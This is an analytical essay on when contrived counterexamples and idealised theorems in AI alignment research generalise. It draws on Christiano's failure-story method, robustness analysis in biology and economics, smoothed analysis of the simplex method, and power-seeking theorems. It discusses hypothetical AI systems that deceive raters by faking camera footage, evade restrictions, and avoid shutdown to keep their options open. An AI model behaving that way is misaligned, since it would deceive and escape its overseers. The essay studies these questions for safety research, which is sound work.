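# Contrived constructions in AI alignment proofs: what they establish and when they generalise

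## What a proof from an artificial setting establishes

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. This is hard because developers train a system on something they can measure, such as people's ratings of its answers, and a system can earn high ratings and pass every test but behave quite differently in situations the tests didn't cover.

Some AI alignment research consists of theorems. A researcher defines a simplified agent, training process or environment and proves that it has some property, good or bad. The simplification is often severe. For example, the agent moves around a grid of a dozen squares, or the human supervisor never makes a mistake. A contrived construction is an example, distribution, environment or assumption that someone designed to make a proof work, not to resemble real cases. Whether such a proof should change anyone's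 mind about real AI systems depends mostly on the kind of claim its author uses it to support.

### All, some and most

In an invented example, an AI assistant manages the files on an office computer, and the safety claim is that it never deletes a file unless its user has asked it to. S(x) is the statement that the assistant follows this rule when the user types the instruction x.

A "for all" claim means that S(x) holds for every possible instruction x. Computer scientists call this a worst-case claim, because S(x) must hold even for the least favourable instruction. A "for some" claim means that at least one instruction has a certain property, for instance that S(x) fails for it. A proof of this is an existence result, which does not show how common such instructions are. A "for most" claim means that S(x) holds with high probability, say 99.9%, when x is drawn from a stated distribution.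 This is an average-case claim, and it has no definite meaning without a specified distribution.

Suppose a researcher constructs a meaningless string of twenty characters that makes the assistant erase its user's backups. This disproves the "for all" claim. The "for most" claim about random strings is unaffected, because with thirty characters to choose from there are 30²⁰ such strings, about 3.5 × 10²⁹, and someone typing at random would almost certainly never hit the bad one. We learn almost nothing from the string about the instructions that office workers actually type.

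Among other things, a construction like this can refute a guarantee. One failing input is enough, however contrived, because the guarantee covered contrived inputs too. The assistant's maker might reasonably reply that the guarantee was only ever about instructions in ordinary English, but that is a new claim with an extra assumption, which the maker now has to state and check. Often the main use of a counterexample is to expose an assumption like this.

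It can also show that something desirable is possible. A toy assistant that provably tidies a ten-file system usefully while obeying the deletion rule refutes the claim that no assistant could do both, provided that claim covers toy systems. The proof doesn't show that anyone can build such an assistant for an office, but it doesn't have to. The complaint that a result "doesn't generalise" is not an objection to a refutation or a possibility proof, because both are complete as they stand.

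The complaint is reasonable when someone uses the construction to suggest what is typical, such as that assistants trained in a certain way tend to delete files, or tend not to. Supporting such a claim takes three things that the construction doesn't provide by itself: a distribution over cases, an argument that the behaviour is common under it, and some reason to think that real systems come from a similar distribution.

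Which kind of claim matters for safety depends on how the input is chosen. If it is drawn at random, one bad string in 10²⁹ is harmless. If it is chosen by an attacker, or by a capable AI system trying to evade its overseers, rarity gives little protection, and the risk depends on whether the attacker or system can find the string. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains a neural network by adjusting its parameters step by step to reduce its errors, does not search for harmful networks. A harmful network that would pass every test is therefore dangerous only to the extent that training is likely to produce it, and a proof that such a network exists does not establish how likely that is.

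### Four meanings of "contrived"

People who dismiss an example as contrived may have any of four things in mind.

- Someone designed it for the proof. This is a fact about where the example came from, and it implies nothing about how often similar cases turn up.
- It is rare under a stated measure, as the bad string is rare among random strings. Change the measure and the verdict can change too.
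- Small changes destroy it. Replace one character and the assistant behaves. Smoothed analysis, which adds a little random noise to bad inputs, tests for this.
- Nobody has seen it in practice. This depends on how long people have been looking, and where.

The bad string may at first be contrived in all four senses. Once the researcher posts it on a website and pranksters start sending it to their colleagues, the fourth sense no longer applies, though the string is as artificial and fragile as before.

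Something can be extremely rare under a natural measure and still be common in practice. Green opsin, one of the light-sensitive proteins behind colour vision, is common in human eyes, but it is a long chain, and the chance of assembling it from scratch at random is minute. As segyges points out in *counting arguments and ai*, it is quite easy to get from red opsin by small changes. Whether evolution finds a protein depends on whether a path of small improvements leads to it, and hardly at all on how many useless proteins surround it.

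A proof about typical neural networks may not apply to the networks people use. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to estimate how often a network will misbehave by analysing its parameters, without waiting for bad behaviour to appear in tests. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by one of its researchers, describes an algorithm that takes the parameters of a simple layered network and estimates its average output on random inputs, more efficiently than one could by running the network on a sample of them. The accuracy guarantee is an average over networks with random parameters. People deploy trained networks, which are highly atypical under that distribution, so the guarantee doesn't establish that the algorithm is accurate on them.

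ARC's researchers hope to close this gap by treating a trained network as a typical draw from some other, narrower distribution, which they would identify by watching the training as it happens. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer learns anything from the code beyond what the program outputs. In the worst case, a network's parameters could be scrambled in this way, and studying the finished network would then reveal nothing beyond its outputs, which is a reason to watch the training too. A scrambled network is highly contrived, but it is enough to refute the claim that studying the finished parameters always suffices, and it has helped to shape the research plan. The plan is at an early stage. ARC admits in the same post that, for turning untypical networks into typical ones, it does not have "a single non-trivial problem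 of this type we fully understand".

### Christiano's research method

In *My research methodology* (2021), Paul Christiano describes a way of doing research based on constructed failures. He calls an AI system egregiously misaligned if it strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. Whether a training method produces such a system depends on what networks learn, how they generalise and how they change with size, all of which were largely unknown. Christiano wanted a training method that would work however those facts turned out, and that would be competitive, so that developers who used it would not fall behind those who did not. The research alternates between proposing an algorithm and telling a plausible story about how it leads to egregious misalignment, and one such story is enough to require a new or revised proposal.

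The post's first proposal trains one model to predict what cameras will record after a series of actions, and another to predict how people would rate the resulting videos. The AI then searches for actions whose predicted videos score well. In the failure story, the predictive model is more accurate about the world than the raters are, and the search finds a plan that quietly gathers resources and uses them to make the cameras show false scenes that raters would like. Christiano thought this was likely to happen eventually, though far from certain. He rejected the proposal simply because the story was consistent with what he knew about the world.

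An obvious fix is to give the raters AI assistants that point out what they have missed. The assistants may not help with things off camera, such as which code a computer is running, if the AI found its model of the world through a search too large to divide into pieces that an assistant could redo. The raters must then either trust a model they cannot inspect or discard it and lose out to competitors.

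The next repair, imitative generalisation, searches only among models of the world that a person can understand. Christiano's counterexample was a model that simulates everything atom by atom, with a short rule for reading the training data off the simulation. Adding facts about people or plans would make this model longer without improving its predictions, so the search leaves them out. The person using the model then cannot tell whether anyone has tampered with the cameras. Such a model turned out to be impossible, since no computer can simulate in atomic detail a world that contains the computer itself. But the same problem arises if the model is merely lower-level than human concepts, or simpler and alien, and Christiano judged that this could happen.

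Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, asked in the comments how to tell when a story is compelling enough to abandon an algorithm. Christiano replied that he treats a story as "plausible until proven implausible", which he called a pretty low bar. In practice, he keeps adding detail to the story. It passes if there seems to be some way to fill in the rest that fits everything known about the world, and fails if the details contradict one another or a known fact. If it conflicts with an assumption he is willing to rely on, he states the assumption and rules out the stories that violate it. A story does not have to be likely to pass, so this standard admits counterexamples that are contrived in all four senses and excludes only those that could not happen.

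Shah wondered whether the standard for a failure story was strict enough. He offered a template in which the designers overlook some circumstance, the model learns a rule that works everywhere else, and disaster follows when the circumstance arises. That story can be told about any algorithm. Christiano answered that he starts from roughly this point, and that the hard part is specifying what about the rule and the circumstance makes the model do something lethal. He conceded that deciding when a story has enough detail takes discretion. Shah liked the method but did not think he could apply it himself. This seems a serious limitation, because whether a failure story counts as a counterexample depends on the judgement of people practised at telling such stories, while anyone can check a counterexample in mathematics.

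A commenter described the goal as finding a single proposal that is safe in every plausible world. Computer scientists approach problems of this form by choosing a candidate, looking for a case that breaks it, adding that case to a list, finding a new candidate that handles everything on the list, and repeating until no breaking case exists. In program design, a solver can sometimes certify that none is left, but in alignment the loop ends when people can no longer think of one, which is a weaker guarantee. Christiano did not expect a literal proof of safety, and thought the best realistic outcome was convincing arguments plus some years of failed attempts to find a flaw. He put the chance of reaching an algorithm with no known failure story at 25–50%. If the search failed, he expected it to turn up simple situations in which misalignment looks inevitable, which he also considered a useful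 result.

Nothing so far requires the artificial cases to resemble real networks. Christiano argued that they are informative anyway. He had seen no alignment scheme that relies on a model being complicated, so he expected that a technique that fails on simple reasoning will probably fail on messy reasoning too. One commenter worried instead that solutions would work on the toy cases and fail on practical ones. Both can be right, because failure on toy cases can be evidence that a technique will fail in practice even if success on them is not evidence that it will work.

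The post originally called egregious misalignment an extreme and somewhat strange failure. One reader objected in the comments that it is the default result of optimising hard for almost anything. Another replied that most conceivable bridges would fall down, yet newly finished bridges reliably stand. Engineers do not pick designs at random. Similarly, we cannot infer what AI developers are likely to build from the fact that most possible designs are dangerous. The first reader answered that somebody has to be able to sketch a bridge that stands, and nobody could yet do this for AI.

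Christiano also rejected the step from "default result of optimising for almost anything" to "default result of trying to build useful AI", but he did not want to rely on the bridge analogy. If someone asked whether a bridge could be made to stand even in the worst case, his gut response would be to ask why that should be possible. An AI that searches for ways to kill its makers seemed to him more like a malicious file that starts logging keystrokes when the user unzips it. Insecure software is common, but he felt that properly written code could prevent this whatever the facts about compression. He presented this as an intuition about whether a worst-case guarantee is attainable. The bridge objection challenges the inference from possible designs to typical ones, so it does not undermine a failure story meant only to refute a guarantee.

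### Theorems with imperfect assumptions

A failure story only needs to be possible, whereas a reassuring theorem helps only if its assumptions hold or if their failure does not matter. In *a brief case for theorems*, the forum writer Cinera argued that powerful AI needs guarantees that still hold at larger scale, in unfamiliar conditions and under adversarial pressure, and that perhaps only formal or nearly formal arguments can provide them.

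Some readers doubted that anyone would ever prove the theorems. One wrote that proofs about deep learning had mostly been a failure because useful proofs are rarely tractable for such complex systems. Another noted that the blockchain Cardano, which was built around formal verification, had not overtaken the faster-moving Ethereum, although Ethereum's head start makes the comparison less clear. Other readers replied that computer security and cryptography rely heavily on proofs, and that working out what theorem to state can take most of the effort. *Is theory good or bad for AI safety?*, a later essay, describes an "elegance trap", in which researchers whose idea succeeded early keep pursuing greater depth or generality long after it has stopped producing anything new.

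The exchange on assumptions began with a reader who said they would happily switch on an AI that was safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture was true. The conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, was unproved, but the evidence for it was very strong. Cinera generalised this to "X implies that this system is safe". Such a theorem guarantees that the system is at least as likely to be safe as X is to be true, so it is most useful when we are much more confident in X than we were in the system's safety before the proof.

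The same reader went further and argued that a proof that some software is corrigible (it lets people correct it or shut it down) "assuming we are in a world run by Newtonian physics" could be strong evidence that it is corrigible in the quantum world too. The bound just given doesn't support this argument, because here X is known to be false. Any added confidence has to come from judging that the proof doesn't really depend on the difference between the two kinds of physics, so that a similar proof would work with the right one. That is easy to believe for ordinary software, but it is still a claim about the proof, and the way to test it is to change the assumption and see which steps fail.

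Another reader doubted that one can tell in advance which differences matter. A team might prove, with differential equations, that its training process produces a corrigible system. The equations treat training as continuous, but real training moves in finite steps, and at one sensitive point a step sends the system in the other direction. Or the contractors who run the training skip a crucial set of exercises and add them only after the model has learned to deceive. The variables in the theorem behave as predicted, but variables outside it dominate the result. Cinera replied that this is theorem-proving done badly, and that one should start from minimal assumptions that describe the real world, check them empirically, and only then build on them. That approach deals reasonably well with the step size, which the team could have found among its own assumptions. It helps less with the contractors'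 mistake, because the contractors appear nowhere in the mathematics. Discussing cryptography under his own post, Christiano expected that for almost any practical system, an outsider with a theoretical background could quickly describe attacks that the security proof doesn't rule out.

In a separate forum thread on the same question, one researcher argued that any proof of a bridge's safety from before engineers understood resonance must have rested on unrealistic assumptions, since bridges did fall when resonance occurred. The other replied that a proof of stability under all outside forces within a given range of strength and frequency would have ruled out collapse by resonance, even if its author had never heard of it. A theorem can therefore cover dangers that nobody has thought of if its assumptions are broad enough to include them and the real forces stay within the assumed range.

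## Testing a result by changing its assumptions

Assumption variation means replacing a false assumption, such as Newtonian physics in the proof about corrigibility, and trying to prove the result again. If the result still holds, it did not depend on the false assumption. If it fails, anyone applying the theorem has to check whether real cases meet that assumption. Biologists, economists and philosophers have argued for sixty years about how much this method can show, because nearly all models in biology and economics contain false assumptions.

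### Independent lies

In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Richard Levins (1966) argued that a faithful model of several interacting species might need a hundred partial differential equations and hundreds of parameters, some of which would each take a lifetime to measure. Nobody could solve the equations, and even if someone could, the solution would be too complicated to interpret. Biologists therefore simplify their models, and then cannot always tell whether a conclusion comes from the biology or from the simplification.

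Levins proposed treating the same problem with several models that simplify in different ways but share a biological assumption. If they all lead to similar results, he called this a robust theorem, and wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". In his main example, three models all led to the conclusion that species in an uncertain environment evolve to live in a wider range of conditions. One model allowed only two kinds of environment and another allowed a continuous range. Only the third included genetics.

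Levins also gave an example of a result that fails the test. Some models imply that species with a high natural growth rate have smaller populations on average. One can derive this from the logistic equation, dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K, where x is the size of the population, r its growth rate and K the number the environment can support. He pointed out that adding a term −px, for animals lost to outside predators, can reverse the result. With K fixed, the population settles at x = K(1 − p/r), which is larger when r is larger. He concluded that nobody could assert the original claim as a biological fact.

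The philosopher Michael Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, described the method in more detail, using a model of predators and prey:

dV/dt = rV − aVP

dP/dt = baVP − mP

V is the number of prey and P the number of predators. The prey multiply at rate r and the predators die at rate m, while a measures how readily predators catch prey and b how efficiently they turn prey into offspring. Setting both rates of change to zero gives the average populations, P = r/a and V = m/(ab), so the ratio of predators to prey is rb/m. A pesticide that kills both species lowers r and raises m, so the ratio falls and the average number of prey rises. This is the Volterra principle, after the mathematician Vito Volterra, who wanted to explain why predatory fish became more common in the Adriatic during the First World War. There was less fishing during the war, and fishing affects predators and prey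 much as a pesticide does.

If we add a limit K on the number of prey, the ratio becomes r(b/m − 1/(aK)). This still falls when r falls or m rises, provided the predators survive. The principle also holds in a third model, which limits how much each predator can eat. In the first model, both populations also rise and fall in regular cycles for ever. These cycles disappear with any limit on the number of prey, so they were a product of the simplification.

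Weisberg divides the method into four steps. A researcher finds a result that a varied group of models share, identifies the common structure that produces it, works out what that structure represents in the world, and then looks for conditions under which the structure no longer produces the result. In the predator models, the common structure is that the number of predators depends mostly on how fast the prey multiply, and the number of prey on how fast the predators die. The robust theorem is that if a system has this structure, then, other things being equal, it will respond to pesticide as the models do. To predict the outcome in a particular field, one still has to check that the structure is there and that nothing else overrides it.

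### Agreement between false models

Economists often derive a familiar result again from slightly different assumptions, sometimes ones as unrealistic as the old. *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis* (Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni, 2010) defends this practice by dividing assumptions into three kinds. Substantial assumptions describe the mechanism the economist cares about and should be roughly true. Galilean assumptions leave out a known influence, as a physicist might leave out air resistance. Tractability assumptions serve only to make the mathematics manageable. A result that depends on a tractability assumption is worrying, since there is usually no reason to believe the assumption is true.

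One example is Paul Krugman's 1991 model of why industry gathers in one region. Krugman assumed that a fixed fraction of every shipment melts away in transit, like an iceberg, so he didn't have to model a transport industry. Other economists later used linear transport costs and a different formula for consumers' preferences. Industry still clustered when transport was cheap, economies of scale were large and firms had strong market power. But when economists added the cost of moving farm goods, which Krugman had left out, industry could stay spread out even where manufactured goods were cheap to ship. This suggested that the cost of moving farm goods has a real influence on where firms settle, which economists could then study.

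In 1993 the biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober argued that a result that survives in every model must be true if one of the models is known to be true. But usually all the models are false, or nobody knows whether any is true. Their agreement may then reflect "something common among the frameworks and not something about the world", in a passage that Kuorikoski and colleagues quote. The method's defenders themselves mention such a case, taken from the philosopher William Wimsatt. Many models of evolution agreed that selection between groups has no effect, but only because they all contained the same hidden simplification.

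Odenbaugh and Alexandrova (2011), in *Buyer beware*, concluded that varying a model's assumptions is useful for discovering hypotheses but does not confirm them. However many assumptions a modeller varies, some false ones always remain. The replacements also tend to come from the same set of modelling techniques, so they are rarely independent. Odenbaugh later restated part of this argument as a dilemma in *Robustness Redux*: the new assumption is either true, in which case we could have used it from the start, or another idealisation, which raises the same worry as before.

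In *Robustness analysis disclaimer*, Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2012) replied that no model has only true assumptions, so this standard would rule out every model. They required only that there be no prior reason to think the old and new assumptions distort the result in the same way, and they saw no such reason for iceberg and linear transport costs. But they partly shared the worry about common frameworks. If a field never questions its core assumptions, they wrote, no amount of robustness analysis will help it find or confirm causes.

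Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, found a deeper problem. If you step on several bathroom scales from different manufacturers and they all show 300 pounds, you have good reason to believe them, because your weight causes each reading, and it would be a remarkable coincidence for scales with unrelated faults to agree on a wrong number. Models differ from scales because whether their equations imply that industry will cluster is a matter of logic, and they would imply the same thing if real industry never clustered. The truth of the conclusion therefore does not explain why the models agree on it.

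This seems right, so we shouldn't count models as we count witnesses. *Derivational Robustness and Independence*, a later paper on the dispute, accepts Harris's criticism but distinguishes a small gain in confidence from high confidence. High confidence in a result requires showing that it is independent of every false assumption, but a small gain requires much less. Suppose we aren't sure whether a result comes from the mechanism or from the iceberg assumption. If we then derive it without the iceberg, we have some more reason to think the mechanism produces it.

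McLoone, Orzack and Sober objected in 2025 that a derivation is a logical truth, and learning a logical truth shouldn't change anyone's probabilities. This would be correct for someone who already knew everything their assumptions imply. Lehtinen replies in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness* that real modellers don't know all these implications, and gives rules for how they should revise their beliefs as they learn them. On this account, the new derivation strengthens only the connection between the mechanism and the result, and evidence that the mechanism operates in the world has to come from somewhere else.

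The method is therefore most reliable for finding out which assumption a result depends on. Suppose that a theorem about AI systems seeking power holds in ten different environments, but that every proof assumes a perfectly rational agent. This suggests that the choice of environment matters little, and that researchers should concentrate on what happens when the agent makes mistakes. The ten proofs don't amount to ten pieces of evidence about real systems, because real systems are not perfectly rational.

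### Adding noise to the worst case

The best-known application of smoothed analysis, which tests whether a bad example survives a little random noise, is to linear programming.

Suppose a factory makes d products and wants a production plan x, a list of how much of each to make, that maximises its profit, c·x. The plan must satisfy n limits on labour, materials and so on, written Ax ≤ b. With three products, the permitted plans form a solid with flat faces, and if there is a best plan, one can be found at a corner. The simplex method, in use since 1948, starts at a corner and moves along edges to better corners until it can't improve. In practice, the number of moves grows roughly in proportion to the size of the problem.

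In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty published a problem that makes the simplex method extremely slow. The aim is to maximise the last variable, subject to 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and, for every later variable, εxⱼ₋₁ ≤ xⱼ ≤ 1 − εxⱼ₋₁, where ε is between 0 and ½. The permitted region is a slightly squashed cube. With two variables and ε = ¼, its corners are (0, 0), (1, ¼), (1, ¾) and (0, 1), in order from worst to best. A single edge connects the worst corner to the best, but if the method starts at the worst and always changes the lowest-numbered variable that brings an improvement, it visits all four. With d variables it visits all 2ᵈ corners, which for 50 variables is more than 10¹⁵.

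Researchers first tried to explain the gap between this and everyday experience with average-case analysis, and proved that the simplex method is fast on random problems. But real linear programs have a great deal of structure, and random ones have none. Spielman and Teng (2001), in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, combined the two approaches. For a version of the simplex method that takes T steps, the smoothed cost is

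C(n, d, σ) = max over A, b, c of E[T(A + G, b + g, c)]

Here an adversary chooses the worst problem, scaled so that each row of A together with its entry in b has length at most 1. Independent Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ is then added to every entry, G to A and g to b. E is the average over this noise. As σ shrinks towards zero, the smoothed complexity approaches the worst case. When σ is large, the noise outweighs the original problem and the smoothed complexity approaches the average case.

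Spielman and Teng proved that a version of the simplex method has smoothed complexity polynomial in n, d and 1/σ. Problems on which this version takes exponentially many steps must therefore be rare near every problem, including Klee and Minty's. This is a much stronger result than showing that they are rare among random problems.

Their bound was proportional to n⁸⁶d⁵⁵σ⁻³⁰, ignoring logarithms, which is far too large to predict anything in practice. If the noise becomes a hundred times smaller, this bound grows by a factor of 10⁶⁰. By 2023, other researchers had reduced that factor to 1,000. Bach and Huiberts (2025), in *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method*, reduced it to 10, with a bound whose main term is proportional to

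σ^(−1/2) · d^(11/4) · (log n)^(7/4)

Their algorithm follows the outline of the shadow that the solid casts on a plane. Earlier proofs fixed the plane in advance and relied on noise in the data to keep it from lining up badly with the solid. Bach and Huiberts choose the plane partly at random, so their proof relies less on the noise. They also showed that, apart from logarithmic factors, no simplex method can depend less on σ. For some problems with a very large number of constraints, the noisy version typically has two corners for which even the shortest connecting route takes a number of steps proportional to σ^(−1/2), up to a logarithmic factor. It is still unknown how the best bound depends on the number of variables, d, since the lower bound grows only as √d.

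In *Beyond Smoothed Analysis*, Bach, Black and colleagues (2025) argue that smoothed analysis is at best an incomplete explanation of why the simplex method is fast in practice. In most real linear programs, fewer than 0.1% of the entries in the constraint matrix A are non-zero, because each constraint involves only a few variables. Gaussian noise makes every entry non-zero, so smoothed problems are quite unlike real ones. Klee and Minty's problem is also mostly zeros. If the noise changes only its non-zero entries, the slow path remains, even when the size of the noise is fixed and doesn't shrink as the problem grows. Varying the noise therefore shows that the result depends on the assumption that noise changes the zero entries too.

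There are other mismatches. In the theory, more noise gives a better guarantee, whereas software manuals tell users to enter their data as precisely as possible. In one standard test problem, random changes of 0.1% to the coefficients of a constraint made the original solution violate it by 150% on average. The coefficients look arbitrary but are probably related to one another in ways that independent noise destroys.

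Bach and colleagues propose fixing the assumptions first. They read textbooks, manuals and source code, interviewed developers, and only then chose a mathematical model. Their model includes features of real software that theorists usually ignore, such as the small constraint violations that a program tolerates. They proved that under these conditions a simplex method takes polynomial time on average. This is a more convincing explanation because they didn't choose the assumptions for the sake of the proof, although they admit that they had to balance realism against what they could analyse.

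Some hard problems stay hard when noise is added. In a Nash equilibrium, no player of a game can do better by changing only their own strategy. Every finite game has an equilibrium, but most computer scientists expect that no efficient method can find one in every game, even with two players. Xi Chen, Xiaotie Deng and Shang-Hua Teng showed in 2006 that the problem stays hard after very small random changes to the payoffs. In 2020 Shant Boodaghians and three co-authors extended this to noise whose size stays constant as the game grows. They built games that contain a random game, and showed that further noise preserves the property of the random game that they needed. These hard games are as contrived as Klee and Minty's cube, in that someone designed them for a proof, but games near them are hard too.

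### Can a model of extinction be simple enough to analyse?

All these tests start from a model that someone can analyse. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) ask whether we could learn anything from such a model about whether AI will cause human extinction. They consider the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would cause human extinction, and take no position on whether it is true.

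They explain their approach with a rocket. Alice says that her rocket will land on the Moon, and Bob says that it will miss, because it is pointing at where the Moon is now and the Moon will have moved by the time it arrives. A model for judging Bob's argument can be inaccurate in many ways, but it has to include the Moon's motion. Kovarik and colleagues do the same for an argument about AI. In brief, people cannot fully specify what they value, and an AI with a slightly wrong goal has reason to take its surroundings apart for resources. In the extreme this would kill everyone, and a sufficiently powerful AI would get round any restrictions. They derive four conditions from this argument and add two general ones:

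- The things that people care about, such as being alive or happy, must not be basic elements of the model. A game in which the agent chooses between actions labelled "help" and "harm" fails.
- The agent must be able to change or dismantle virtually any part of the environment.
- Some outcomes must represent human extinction.
- The agent must have at least one way round restrictions. It might act through other agents that respond flexibly, copy itself, tamper with restrictions that are part of the environment, or exploit something the designer didn't know about.
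- Whoever built or chose the model must have been aiming mainly at reasonable accuracy. Chess is a good model of chess but not of a medieval war.
- An outstanding team of experts must be able to find near-optimal strategies for the goals in question, and prove that they are near-optimal. Some variants of poker pass. The real world fails, and so would a simulation of it running on Newtonian physics.

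Every condition except the last tends to make a model more complicated, and so less likely to meet the last one. A model that fails only the last condition could still be useful for experiments, but these may require building more and more powerful AI. The paper concludes that the risk of extinction from AI, if it is real, might be invisible to current scientific methods.

They suggest that possibly no model meets all six conditions, but they don't prove it. The last condition is also stricter than rigorous theory needs, because one can sometimes prove what optimal behaviours have in common without being able to work them out. In the board game Hex, a short proof shows that the first player can always win, but it doesn't show how, and nobody knows a winning strategy for large boards. Similarly, Spielman and Teng proved something about every linear program without solving any of them.

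Kovarik and colleagues accept that separate, simpler models of parts of the problem might also be informative. The argument's conclusion depends on every step, so a model of a single step could cast doubt on the whole argument, for example by showing how a restriction could hold against an arbitrarily capable agent. Supporting the argument with separate models is harder because the steps interact. An agent that can dismantle anything can presumably also dismantle whatever is meant to restrain it, and separate models might miss this.

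The accuracy condition excludes all contrived constructions. This is reasonable here because "virtually any goal" is a claim about most goals in the real world, so an artificial world in which one goal is harmless wouldn't refute it. Contrived cases can refute a worst-case safety guarantee, so excluding them would not be reasonable when testing one.

Levins's hundred equations were also too complicated to solve, but biologists made progress by comparing simple models that they knew to be false. They could check the results, since Volterra had records of fish catches from the Adriatic, and biologists can test the principle by spraying a field and counting the insects. Nobody can run the corresponding test for human extinction, and Kovarik and colleagues point out that even indirect evidence typically requires building the kind of AI that might be dangerous. This difficulty of testing is a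 stronger reason for pessimism than the complexity of the models.

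## Power-seeking and off-switch theorems under other assumptions

One step in the argument that AI could cause human extinction is what philosophers call instrumental convergence. Agents with very different goals may all try to stay switched on and gain resources, because doing so usually helps an agent get more of whatever it finally wants. This step is simple enough to analyse by itself. Several theorems support it in simplified environments, and later researchers have changed most of the theorems' assumptions. A separate, more reassuring group of theorems concerns a robot that lets people switch it off because it isn't sure what they want.

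### Counting reward functions

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, describe the agent's world as a Markov decision process, with a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state after the agent acts. A reward function assigns a number to every state. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, makes a reward t steps ahead worth γᵗ times as much as the same reward now. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns the highest expected total discounted reward. Researchers usually fix the reward function and look for the best policy, but Turner and colleagues study what optimal policies have in common across many reward functions.

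Suppose one move ends the game in A, while another takes the agent to a junction where it can choose between B and C. The agent cares only about where it ends up, and the three endings are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. There are six possibilities:

| A | B | C | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | End in A |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | End in A |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Keep the choice |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Keep the choice |
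| 0 | 10 | 5 | Keep the choice |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Keep the choice |

Four of the six reward functions favour keeping the choice. The same is true for any three different rewards, because the highest falls on A in only two of the six arrangements. If A stands for shutdown, most of these reward functions favour avoiding it.

The six rows form an orbit, which is the set of all the reward functions one can get from a single one by rearranging its rewards among the states. Turner and colleagues say that "most" reward functions favour one option over another if, in every orbit, at least as many members favour the first as favour the second. Swapping the rewards of A and B turns any row in which A is best into one in which keeping the choice is best. Different rows always give different results, so at least as many rows favour keeping the choice as favour A. A similar argument works in larger environments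 if what the agent can do after one move includes a relabelled copy of what it can do after the other.

In the model, shutdown is a state that the agent can never leave. If there are at least two other states where the agent could stay for ever, most reward functions make it optimal for a very patient agent to avoid shutdown. In Pac-Man, for example, dodging the ghost is optimal under most reward functions, even though few of them resemble the game's score.

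The definition of "most" also covers uncertainty about the reward function, in which case one permutes a whole probability distribution. Suppose training makes A the best ending 70% of the time, and B and C 15% each. Keeping the choice is then optimal only 30% of the time, so the conclusion reverses for this agent. The theorem is still true because the orbit contains two other distributions that favour keeping the choice, one where B is best 70% of the time and one where C is, although neither describes the training that was actually run.

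Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that "most" gives every permutation equal weight, although some may be more likely in practice. They add in their discussion that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They also note that their results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power, and they only conjecture that patient agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

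To connect keeping options open with power, they define the agent's power in a state s as how well it could do from there on average over reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the largest total discounted reward the agent can earn from s onwards. R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the agent can no longer affect. The fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If the rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the agent's power is 1/2 in A (the average of one draw) and 2/3 at the junction (the average of the larger of two draws).

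Optimal agents don't always seek power in this sense. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues give an environment where one move keeps three final destinations within reach and the other leads more directly to only two of them. The first move gives more power (3/4 versus 2/3), but the second is optimal two-thirds of the time, because the longer route is worth taking only to reach the third destination.

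The result also depends on how patient the agent is. An agent with γ = 0 cares only about the next step, so in the A, B, C example it would compare the reward at A with the reward at the junction. If those rewards are independent draws from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be higher, so keeping the choice open no longer has an advantage.

### From optimal agents to trained ones

Training rarely produces an optimal policy in complex environments, so optimality was an obvious assumption to drop. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) showed that the argument holds without it, as long as rearranging some setting, such as the reward function, can redirect the agent's behaviour. Suppose that each setting that leads the agent to shutdown can be rearranged in n ways that lead it elsewhere, and that all the resulting settings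 are different. Then at least n times as many settings lead elsewhere as lead to shutdown. In the example, n is 2, which gives the ratio of four to two. With shutdown and 99 other endings, an agent that picks the ending with the highest reward would avoid shutdown under 99% of the rearrangements. The original theorem guaranteed only that at least half would favour the larger set.

Turner and Tadepalli call this condition retargetability. An agent that ignores rewards and picks an ending at random will end up in B or C two thirds of the time, and it meets the condition, though nobody would say that it wants power. "Power-seeking" here means that behaviour ends up in the larger set of outcomes under most settings, whatever the reason.

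The condition also excludes some agents, such as one that always goes to A whatever the rewards are. It excludes weak learners too. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player collects treasure from rooms full of traps, a well-known learning algorithm called DQN never learns to leave the first room, however much the treasure elsewhere is worth. A better explorer that can reach the nearby rooms will stay for a key if keys are worth more than swords and leave for a sword if swords are worth more, so changing their values redirects it. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods will generally be more retargetable. They argued in 2022 that agents were not yet dangerous in this way because they couldn't learn such complex plans, but this reason weakens as agents improve.

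The result reverses if an agent's settings rank its moves instead of the possible endings. Suppose the player has five moves and four are immediately fatal. An agent whose settings rank the endings will tend to survive, because far more endings lie beyond the safe move. But if the settings rank the moves, four fifths of the rearrangements put a fatal move at the top. The original result therefore depends on agents choosing actions for their long-term consequences. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargeting over actions less worrying, but also less useful.

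Another assumption is that a reward function describes what the trained agent wants. In practice, developers use rewards to adjust a network, which doesn't necessarily end up pursuing reward. Turner has since written that the first paper made this mistake to a large degree and the second to a lesser degree, and has agreed with critics that studying optimal policies was misguided. Turner now thinks the theorems have interesting implications for agents that plan towards their own goals, but not for policies that are optimal for a training reward.

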